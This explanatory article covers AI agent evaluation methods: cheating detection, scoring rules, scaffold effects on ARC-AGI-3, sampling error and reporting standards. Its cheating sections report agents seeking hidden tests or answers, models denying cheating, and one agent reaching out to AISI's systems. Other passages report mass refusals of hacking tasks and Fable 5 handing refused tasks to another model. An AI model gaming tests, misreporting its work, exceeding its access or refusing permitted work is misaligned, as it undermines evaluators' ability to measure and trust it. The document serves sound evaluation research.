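A list of passes and failures can't reveal most of these problems. For *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of transcripts and collected cases where scores were misleading. Errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had caused evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50% how often agents succeed five times in a row. Kirgis and colleagues recommend saving everything the agent received at the start, every action and error message, the final submission, and the grader's input and decision.

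In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models on 71 hacking tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals. It usually submitted these refusals as answers, and it used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI couldn't tell whether the model could do the tasks it had never tried, so its low score didn't necessarily show a lack of skill. Other models gave up less openly. They declared the task impossible or asked the user for help, then stopped using their tools.

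*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) suggests reading some transcripts in full and choosing others by their length, score or error messages. The following table combines this advice with faults that AISI, Anthropic and Epoch AI found.

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The same error in many runs | A missing tool, a network fault or a limit on requests | Whether the errors come from one task, machine or host |
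| A pass in far fewer steps than usual | A leaked answer, a shortcut or a lax grader | The whole transcript |
| Hundreds of similar messages | Refusal, or an agent stuck in a loop | What the repeated message says |
| Long messages but few commands | The agent has given up or can't work with the scaffold | Whether it used its tools more at the start |
| Runs that stop without an answer | A memory limit, a time limit or a cut-off reply | The machine's error log |
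| Hard tasks solved but easy ones failed | Leaked answers to the hard tasks, or faults in the easy ones | Whether known solutions to the easy tasks still pass |
| More reasoning makes no difference | The host never received the setting | How many reasoning tokens the model used |
| Scores that change from day to day | Busy servers or different machines | The same tasks on another day |

People can't read every transcript of a large test, so the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, used AI models as reviewers. CAISI describes this in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. METR searches for suspicious runs with AI models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change any scores before METR calculates the time horizon.

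Dubois and colleagues show how to build an AI reviewer, using refusals as their example. They first searched transcripts for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. They then gave an AI model definitions of four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal, and tried it on ten transcripts, then ten more. Sometimes the reviewer started doing the hacking task instead of judging the transcript, so the researchers clarified its instructions.

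They also recommend making the reviewer quote the passage that supports its verdict, because reviewers sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. People should then check a sample of the reviewer's verdicts, including some on transcripts it didn't flag, as they would for a grader. An evaluator who changes the reviewing model has to repeat this check.

### Finding cheating

Evaluators define cheating differently. METR counts exploiting a fault in the environment or using a forbidden method as cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) gives CAISI's broader definition, which covers any solution that exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, explains that this definition depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model understood that its solution was against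 the rules.

In the bicycle-hire example, one agent passed in 11 minutes by restoring an old version of the program. The instructions didn't forbid this, so reviewers who consider only explicit rules might accept the pass. The pass is invalid under CAISI's definition, because restoring a file doesn't test the ability to repair connected faults. That definition suits a capability test, but reviewers judging whether the model is trustworthy would also need to know whether it had broken a rule it understood.

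When CAISI searched its old transcripts, it found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of those from Cybench and 4.8% of those from its internal version of CVE-Bench. At a rate of 0.3%, an evaluator who reads only a random sample of 100 transcripts would find no cheating about three times in four.

Models try to cheat more often than they succeed. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked on its hacking tasks had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI considers its counts lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss some cases. It found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability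 result, and knows of no published result that includes successful cheating.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is unreliable. Models in AISI's tests didn't consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. Reviewers therefore need to check the agent's actions against the rules.

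A faulty task can also cause a security problem. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The agent tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems. This triggered a security alert but did no damage. Testing the task with a known solution first would probably have exposed the error.

### Rules in the instructions

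Telling agents not to cheat doesn't always work. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a 2025 METR test in which agents cheated in 80% of runs with the original instructions and in 95% when the instructions asked them to use only methods the designer probably intended. Both figures are multiples of 5%, so they could come from as few as 20 runs each, in which case the increase could easily be chance. Still, the figures show no sign that the request helped.

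*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* repeated one of METR's research tasks ten times with OpenAI's o3 model, and an AI judge found cheating in all ten runs. Its author suspected that the model had misunderstood the task. The task was to speed up a training program, and the model might have thought that skipping the training was a legitimate way to do it. If that is the cause, telling the model what it must not change should reduce cheating more than a general request to be honest.

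METR also believes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often agents cheat. If two evaluators use different wording, a difference in their cheating rates may not come from the models. Everyone running a benchmark should therefore give agents the same rules.

Hamin and Edelman recommend writing clear rules as well as closing loopholes. Even if an agent ignores a rule against searching for published solutions, reviewers can at least agree that it broke the rule. If the task doesn't need internet access, removing it is more reliable than a rule against using it. After any such fix, the evaluator should rerun the affected tasks for every model in the comparison.

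### Three ways to score GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks in June 2026, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In some runs, the agent tried to obtain the hidden tests or the expected answer instead of doing the work. The estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
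|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each rule makes a different assumption about what would have happened if the agent had worked honestly. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the agent would have failed, which underestimates an agent that could have done the task but found a quicker route. Counting it as success assumes that the agent would have succeeded, but it may have cheated because it was stuck. Leaving these runs out assumes that cheating is unrelated to whether the agent could have succeeded.

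An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent would succeed in 40 of 100 runs without cheating. It cheats in 40 of the runs, gets the right answer each time it cheats, and the evaluator always catches it.

| Score if the evaluator… | Cheats only when it would fail | Cheats equally often either way | Cheats only when it would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts cheating as failure | 40% | 24% | 0% |
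| Leaves the runs out | 67% | 40% | 0% |
| Counts cheating as success | 80% | 64% | 40% |

Each rule gives the right answer, 40%, in only one case. If agents cheat mostly when they can't do a task, leaving out the runs where they cheat removes failures and keeps successes. It can also remove whole tasks. METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks, so the fitted curve depended more on shorter tasks, which the model usually completes. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

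METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability. They depend on which cheating attempts METR detected and how it scored them. Undetected cheating raises even the lowest estimate, and mistaking an honest success for cheating lowers it. Two of the estimates also far exceed 16 hours, the most that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

METR relied on other evidence to judge the model's risk. The long-term trend in AI and benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer, suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. Under a confidentiality agreement, OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

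An evaluator in the same position can publish the score under all three rules and the number of flagged runs on each task. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the affected tasks would give evidence of what the agent can do without cheating. If there isn't time for that, counting cheating as failure gives the most cautious estimate of what the agent has demonstrated, but a safety official shouldn't treat that estimate as the most the model can do.

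## Comparing models tested under different conditions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize, tests agents on puzzle games played on a grid of coloured squares. The games come with no rules or stated goal, so the agent has to work out what counts as winning by choosing actions and seeing what changes. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, but in a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. In ARC Prize's standard scaffold it scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives Fable's score in the standard scaffold as 81.2%, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gave it as 79% in November.

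These scores depend on how many actions an agent takes to complete each level, so they aren't the percentage of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level in about that many actions or fewer. OpenAI estimates that the average person in ARC Prize's trials scored only 48% on the public games, probably in part because each level's baseline excludes people who didn't finish it.

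### Which comparisons the scores allow

The two scaffolds differ in what the model remembers. In the standard scaffold, every model gets the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes it writes. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features each developer built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, the hidden reasoning stays available from one move to the next, and a summary replaces the oldest material when the record gets too long.

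| Model | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 to 19 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |

Fable's 97.7% score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't list the scaffold. The table's score for Gemini 4 Argon matches the adapter score that Faisal reports, so Fable's is probably an adapter score too.

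Models can be compared using two scores in the same column. Fable leads Astra by about 10 points with the minimal interface, but Astra leads by about 2 points when each uses its developer's memory features. The difference between two scores in the same row is how much a model gains from those features. Astra's 100% and Fable's 79% are in different rows and columns, so the 21-point gap could come from the models, the scaffolds or both.

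A fixed correction doesn't work, because the gap differs so much between models. For example, adding Astra's 30-point gap to Fable's standard score would give 109%. The only way to find out how Fable does in the other scaffold is to run it there.

Comparisons over time can go wrong in the same way. ARC Prize's table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.8% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September in one column, but the first score comes from the standard scaffold and the second from the adapter. In the standard scaffold alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in two months. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the same model scores 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. That title overstates the harness's role. The newer model must account for much of the 99.9%,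 because GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory features when OpenAI tested it in July, on a somewhat different set of games.

Scores also depend on how much reasoning effort the evaluator requests, far more in the standard scaffold than with the adapter. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings. In the standard scaffold, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%. The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different settings, the first from maximum effort and the second from high effort. At maximum effort, the adapter score was 98.6%.

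### One common scaffold or each model's best

OpenAI argues against a common scaffold in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play simple games. When they examined its attempts, they found that the official scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

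OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI trains and sells its models with this setup, so it argues that the official test measured a configuration its customers don't use in ChatGPT or Codex.

ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports. If every model gets the same interface, no developer can raise its score by building better software around the model. ARC Prize also believes that a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games using only its own notes. It is reasonable to test for this ability, but how well a product works is a different question.

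A common interface can still suit some models better than others, as AgencyBench's scaffold did. The July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older type of connection that lacked certain features.

Letting each model use its best scaffold is also difficult, because nobody knows whether a better one remains to be found. On the same public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, 38.3% with OpenAI's settings and 95.35% in Schema, a scaffold in which the model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report the Schema result for their own scaffold in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and ARC Prize hasn't verified it. Comparing two models in their best known scaffolds therefore partly measures how much work people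 have put into each scaffold.

Part of Schema's score comes from how its runs were chosen. After running every game once, Zeng and colleagues used a higher reasoning effort to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. As in other tests, rerunning failures this way raises the score even if the agent hasn't improved.

The adapter scores also barely separate the leading models, since all three in the table above score between 97.5% and 100%. The standard scores span about 30 points, but that spread may mostly reflect how well a model performs without its memory features, which hardly matters to a buyer whose product includes them.

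To rank products, an evaluator should run each model in the scaffold its developer sells. To compare the models themselves, it is better to test all of them in several scaffolds than to look for one neutral scaffold. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with labels, and OpenAI's complaint was probably one reason. When the ranking changes between scaffolds, as it does for Astra and Fable, the evaluator should report both rankings and not name an overall winner.

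### Sampling error

Even under identical conditions, a small lead may come from the choice of tasks. If models A and B each attempt the same 100 tasks once in the same scaffold, and A solves 60 while B solves 66, B might not lead on a different set of tasks.

| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 52 | 8 |
| A fails | 14 | 26 |

The evaluator wants to know whether B would also lead on other tasks of this kind. The standard error of the difference is roughly how far the measured lead would typically fall from the lead on an unlimited supply of such tasks. If the evaluator knows only the two totals, the usual formula treats the results as two independent samples:

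standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.66 × 0.34 / 100) = 0.068, or 6.8 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the interval for B's 6-point lead runs from −7 to 19 points.

This formula ignores the fact that both models attempted the same tasks, so an easy set would have raised both scores. The 78 tasks on which the models had the same result contribute nothing to the lead, which comes entirely from the 22 on which they differed. The paired formula uses those:

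standard error = √(((8 + 14) / 100 − 0.06²) / 100) = 0.047, or 4.7 points

The interval narrows to between −3 and 15, but it still includes zero. If the models were equally good, and each had an even chance of winning each of the 22 tasks, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time.

If the same pattern continued, the evaluator would need about 230 tasks for the interval to exclude zero if both models attempted the same tasks, compared with about 500 if they attempted separate sets. Pairing requires each model's result on each task, so readers of a report that gives only the totals have to use the wider, unpaired interval.

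Both formulas assume that tasks are independent, but many collections contain families of similar tasks. Suppose the 100 tasks come in families of five, and the differences between the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.3 for any two tasks in the same family. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 1.5, which raises the paired figure from 4.7 points to 6.9. The evaluator can allow for this by treating each family as the unit of analysis, as METR does when it resamples its tasks.

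Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. Epoch AI's bars extend one standard error on either side of a score, making them about half as wide as a 95% interval. If two such bars of equal length just touch, the gap between the scores is about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference, assuming independent samples. Two models with the same true score would show a gap at least that large about one time in six.

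### What repeated runs can reduce

An agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeating the runs averages out this luck but doesn't make the tasks any more representative. The variance of the difference between two models (the square of its standard error) therefore has two parts:

variance = (variation between tasks + variation between runs / number of runs) / number of tasks

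In the example of A and B, the two kinds of variation add up to 0.216. If half of this comes from luck between runs of the same task, running each of the 100 tasks five times would lower the standard error from 4.7 points to 3.6, and an unlimited number of runs would lower it to 3.3. Either way, B's 6-point lead would still be less than two standard errors. Running 500 different tasks once each would take the same number of runs as running 100 tasks five times, and would give a standard error of 2.1 points.

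Repeated runs are enough if the claim concerns only these 100 tasks. A firm that wants to automate only those tasks, for example, doesn't need to know how the models would do on others, and with enough runs it can find out which model is better at its 100. Most published comparisons, however, imply that their results also hold for other tasks.

Repeating a test also doesn't remove errors that affect every run in the same way. Epoch AI ran an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond and got an average of 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Anthropic had reported 65%. A single run on the benchmark's 198 questions would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the 15 extra runs hardly reduced it. The 10-point gap is more than three times the standard error. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but couldn't identify which ones, because developers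 often don't publish their prompts.

The answer format is one such setting. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs on the same questions, although random guessing among four answers would give about 25%. The model often failed to write its answer in the required format, and Epoch AI's grader gives no credit for such answers. Another hundred runs would have made the average more precise without correcting for these formatting failures.

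### Separating the model from its scaffold

Sampling error measures the effect of choosing one set of tasks rather than another. An evaluator ranking models also has to consider that a different scaffold might have changed their order. Generalizability theory accounts for the effects of tasks and scaffolds together. Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed it for educational and psychological tests, in which a pupil's mark may depend on the question and the examiner as well as on the pupil's ability.

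The theory divides the variation in results into parts and asks which parts matter for a particular claim. For a ranking of models, there are four:

- **Model:** some models do better than others across tasks and scaffolds. This is what the evaluator wants to measure.
- **Model–task:** a model may be unusually good at particular tasks.
- **Model–scaffold:** a model may do unusually well in a particular scaffold, as Astra does with its adapter.
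- **Residual:** this contains luck and anything peculiar to one combination of model, task and scaffold.

The list leaves out task difficulty because a hard task that lowers every model's chances equally doesn't change their order. It also leaves out the general quality of a scaffold, which doesn't change the order if every model runs in the same scaffolds.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, turn these parts into a measure of rank reliability, the share of the variation in measured model differences that would persist under new tasks and scaffolds. If V stands for a variance and every model attempts every task in every scaffold, then:

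rank reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model–task) / tasks + V(model–scaffold) / scaffolds + V(residual) / (tasks × scaffolds)]

More tasks shrink the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but not the third. More scaffolds shrink the third and fourth.

Hardy and colleagues measure the variances in log-odds, a scale on which a 50% chance of success is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. Suppose that V(model) is 1, V(model–task) is 1 and V(model–scaffold) is 0.5. The residual is 3.29 (π²/3), a constant that comes with the statistical model. With one scaffold and 50 tasks:

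rank reliability = 1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/50) = 1 / 1.586 = 0.63

The same calculation gives the reliability of other designs:

| Scaffolds | Tasks | Runs for each model | Rank reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 0.65 |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 3 | 17 | 51 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 0.83 |

Tripling the number of tasks raises reliability by only 0.02. Dividing the original 50 or so runs among three scaffolds raises it by 0.15, even though each scaffold then gets only 17 tasks. Setting up two more scaffolds takes some work, but an evaluator with only one scaffold gains little by writing more tasks.

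Reliability is easier to interpret as the chance of putting two models in the right order. If the models' abilities and the measurement errors both follow a bell curve, a test with a reliability of 0.63 ranks a randomly chosen pair correctly about 79% of the time. The figure is about 86% at a reliability of 0.83 and 50% at a reliability of zero.

A buyer may want to rank complete products instead, each consisting of a model and its scaffold. A scaffold's quality and its fit with the model then become part of what the buyer is measuring. To calculate this reliability, suppose also that the general quality of scaffolds has a variance of 0.5, and that scaffolds' strengths on particular tasks have a variance of 1. With 50 tasks:

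rank reliability of products = (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / [(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) + (1 + 1 + 3.29) / 50] = 2 / 2.106 = 0.95

The same variances therefore give 0.95 for a ranking of products and 0.63 for a ranking of models from one scaffold.

### Results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Hardy and colleagues found the same contrast in real results. Most of their data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues introduced in 2025 to bring agent benchmarks together. It contains 29,923 runs on nine benchmarks, covering customer service, web browsing, scientific programming, software repair and other work. The runs use 54 models and 13 scaffolds, with two or three scaffolds on each benchmark. Hardy and colleagues count a model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

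| What the evaluator ranks | Rank reliability across the nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Model–scaffold pairs | 0.935 to 0.994 |
| Models | 0.148 to 0.841 |

Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on websites, has the lowest reliability for comparing models, at 0.148. That means about a 63% chance of ordering two models correctly. The benchmark already has 300 tasks, and an unlimited number would raise its reliability only to 0.153. Unlimited tasks would add no more than 0.1 to the reliability of any of the nine benchmarks.

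On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the estimated agreement between two scaffolds' rankings of the same models on the same tasks ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. Changing the scaffold could also change which tasks an agent solved without changing its total. Across all nine benchmarks, there was an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model.

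If the claim is about agents' work in general, an evaluator can also spread the tasks over several benchmarks, so that an advantage a model has on only one of them carries less weight. Hardy and colleagues estimate that dividing a fixed number of tasks among all nine benchmarks in HAL, rather than using one, would raise the reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running all of HAL costs more than $47,000, but they project that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of about 0.71 for $8,144.

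Across four other benchmarks, the estimates of model ability put an average of about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as the benchmark did, compared with 73% for simple averages of the HAL scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and the confidence intervals overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The weakest part of the study is its evidence on scaffolds. It has only two or three per benchmark, which is very few for estimating how much scaffolds vary. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, so it could be almost nil or moderate. Many model–scaffold combinations are also missing. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, HAL has 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so only one model ran in both. On its version of SWE-bench Verified, only two of 24 models ran in both. Much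 of the estimate for those benchmarks must therefore come from the study's statistical assumptions.

The choice of scaffolds in HAL may also exaggerate how much scaffolds matter. One general scaffold appears on eight of the nine benchmarks, mostly alongside scaffolds built for a particular benchmark. Scores from a general scaffold and a specialized one could easily differ more than scores from two mature coding scaffolds, which differed little in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. HAL also has few repeated runs of the same model, task and scaffold, so Hardy and colleagues couldn't separate luck from effects specific to one combination of the three.

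A benchmark's rank reliability depends on how much the models differ. In the invented example, three scaffolds and 50 tasks gave a reliability of 0.83. If the evaluator compares only leading models and their abilities are half as spread out, V(model) falls from 1 to 0.25 and the reliability falls to 0.55. A benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones can therefore be poor at ranking the top five. Treating each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model probably widens the spread in HAL, since the same model can do far worse at minimal effort.

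A benchmark can rank models reliably even when their scores are unreliable. If a new set of tasks is harder for every model, all the scores can fall while the order stays the same. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark they examined. Unreliable scores matter to a safety official whose policy takes effect when a model passes a fixed score.

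### What a report must state

A reader can compare two scores only if both reports describe how the evaluators obtained them. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks in full and found that none described this adequately. ARC Prize and Epoch AI have published their own reporting practices. ARC Prize releases a file for each model with its exact name, reasoning levels and token limits, labels the scaffold, and posts replays of the agents' ARC-AGI-3 games. Epoch AI publishes the code that defines its tasks and, for most of its own benchmarks, the full record of each run.

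Each test needs its own report, even if the tester has a general policy on its website. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, but ARC Prize lists costs from $17,332 to $49,791 for GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3. It also bases each score on a single run, so you can't tell from its figures alone how much a score would vary by chance.

Time pressure can also affect test conditions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the testing window was short, so ARC Prize ran ARC-AGI-3 only at high reasoning effort. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort. Reporting the settings lets readers see that Opus 5 might have scored differently at maximum effort.

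A score reported under one model's name sometimes includes another model's work. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, in which Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The handover appeared in a separate log, not in the model's reply. The evaluators reported both the combined results and the results for the tasks Fable 5 did alone. Both are useful, but the second set excludes the tasks Fable 5 refused, so it is comparable only with another model's results on the same tasks.

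At a minimum, a report should contain the following:

| What to state | Why a comparison needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and reasoning effort | In the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum |
| Task set, its version, and any tasks left out | GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 7.8% on the set that ARC Prize keeps off the internet |
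| Scaffold, tools, prompts and handling of memory | GPT-6.2 Astra gained 30 points from its adapter |
| Limits on tokens, time, money and computer memory | A limit that stops one agent early may not affect another |
| Number of runs, and the rule for choosing among them | Zeng and colleagues reran low-scoring games and kept the better result |
| Grader, its version and its known error rates | A lenient grader helps weak models most |
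| Refusals, crashes, cheating and substitute models | Opus 4.8 did some of the work in tests of Fable 5 |
| Standard error, and how the evaluator calculated it | Epoch AI's bars are half as wide as the more usual kind |
| Result of every run on every task | Readers can make a paired comparison only with these |
| Who ran the test, and any interest in the result | OpenAI chose the settings that tripled its own model's score |

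If the tasks are secret, the evaluator can publish the results by task number, so that "task 17" means the same task for every model. Outsiders can then make paired comparisons without seeing the tasks. The evaluator should also store the configuration files and the exact version of the code, since a scaffold can change within weeks.

The main facts can fit into one paragraph. For models A and B, it might read:

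> We ran models A and B (versions of 3 November, high reasoning effort) once each on all 100 tasks in version 2 of the collection. Both used version 1.4 of the same scaffold, with a command line, no internet access and at most 20 million tokens per run, counting input and output. A solved 60 tasks and B solved 66. B solved 14 tasks that A failed, and A solved 8 that B failed. B's lead of 6 points has a paired 95% interval of −3 to 15, so we do not claim that B is better. We restarted two runs after machine failures and found no refusals or cheating. We tested only one scaffold and do not know whether B would also score higher than A in another. The results for each task, the prompts and the configuration files accompany this report. Neither developer paid for the test.

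## Comparing scores across years and benchmarks

Evaluators who test two models together can give both the same tasks, scaffold and budget. But measuring AI progress since 2023 requires comparing results produced years apart, often on different tests. Any change to the test can look like a change in the models.

### What breaks a time series

| Change | Effect on the trend | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
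| Saturation | Progress seems to slow as scores approach the maximum | Add harder tasks before the best models reach the top |
| Repaired tasks | Scores move although the models are the same | Run older models again on the repaired tasks |
| New version of the benchmark | Old and new scores describe different tasks | Run several models on both versions |
| New scaffold | Some models gain and others lose | Run the same models and tasks in both scaffolds |
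| Withdrawn models | Nobody can measure the early points again | Test old models on new tasks before they disappear |
| Rising budgets | Newer models gain most, so the trend gets steeper | Redraw the trend at one fixed budget |

The choice of models also affects the trend. METR has limited capacity, so it may measure a model some time after its release or skip it. Frequent small releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) guards against this by analyzing four versions of its data. One includes only models that set a record, another includes only the main numbered releases, and two use daily values. The main conclusions were the same for all four versions.

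### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, it also replaced Vivaria, its own software for running agents, with the AI Security Institute's Inspect. It then re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR says some of the others were no longer available, some were far from the frontier when they came out, and very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

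| Model | Old horizon, in minutes | New horizon, in minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for early models fell and those for recent models rose, so the trend became steeper. GPT-5 came out 877 days after GPT-4. On the old tasks, the horizon grew from 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 to 138 minutes for GPT-5, which is 4.7 doublings, or one every 188 days. On the new tasks, it grew from 3.5 to 214 minutes, or one doubling every 148 days. If METR had run only GPT-5 on the new tasks and kept GPT-4's old estimate, it would have calculated a doubling time of 165 days, which is wrong for both sets of tasks.

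Mixing versions also distorts a comparison of two recent models. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old tasks and 1.5 times on the new ones. Dividing Opus 4.5's new estimate by GPT-5's old one would give a ratio of 2.3.

METR fits its trend to many models, not just two, and gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Old collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
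| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures since 2019 agree partly because both use the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Since 2023, the doubling time is about a fifth shorter on the new tasks, so growth is about a quarter faster. The new doubling time of 131 days is within the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but METR points out that this is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two collections share most of their tasks. The two estimates also cover slightly different sets of models.

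METR tried to separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks. It ran five models on the old tasks in both systems and three models on the new tasks in both. For o3, the results were:

| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

Changing the tasks first adds 22 minutes, and changing the software then adds 3. Changing the software first takes away 16 minutes, and changing the tasks then adds 41. Much of this difference is probably due to chance, but it shows why an evaluator can't always divide a revision's effect neatly between its parts. METR concluded that, across the models, the software explained a relatively small share of the change.

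### Choosing where the trend starts

The starting date changes the doubling time more than the revision did. Depending on the starting date, the doubling time on the new tasks is 196, 131 or 89 days, which means the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6, 6.9 or 17 a year. The longest measured horizon at the beginning of 2026 was about five hours, so at these rates it would be roughly 18, 35 or 87 hours a year later.

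Forecasters had to choose among such trends. In January, Cotra predicted about 24 hours by the end of 2026, a little above the long-run trend, in case progress had sped up. In March, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary, calls the faster growth the most relevant news in METR's revision and notes that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 depended on only six data points.

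In METR's next revision, on 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added a set of longer tasks, TH2. The doubling time came to about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the added tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. Some are also more open-ended, and models did worse on work that required judgement.

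A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days. That is faster than the earlier trend since 2023 (131 days) and slower than the one since 2024, so it doesn't alone show that progress has sped up or slowed down. Accounts also differ on the "original" doubling time. Newsroom America gives four months, which is close to the 131-day figure, but METR's first published figure was seven months.

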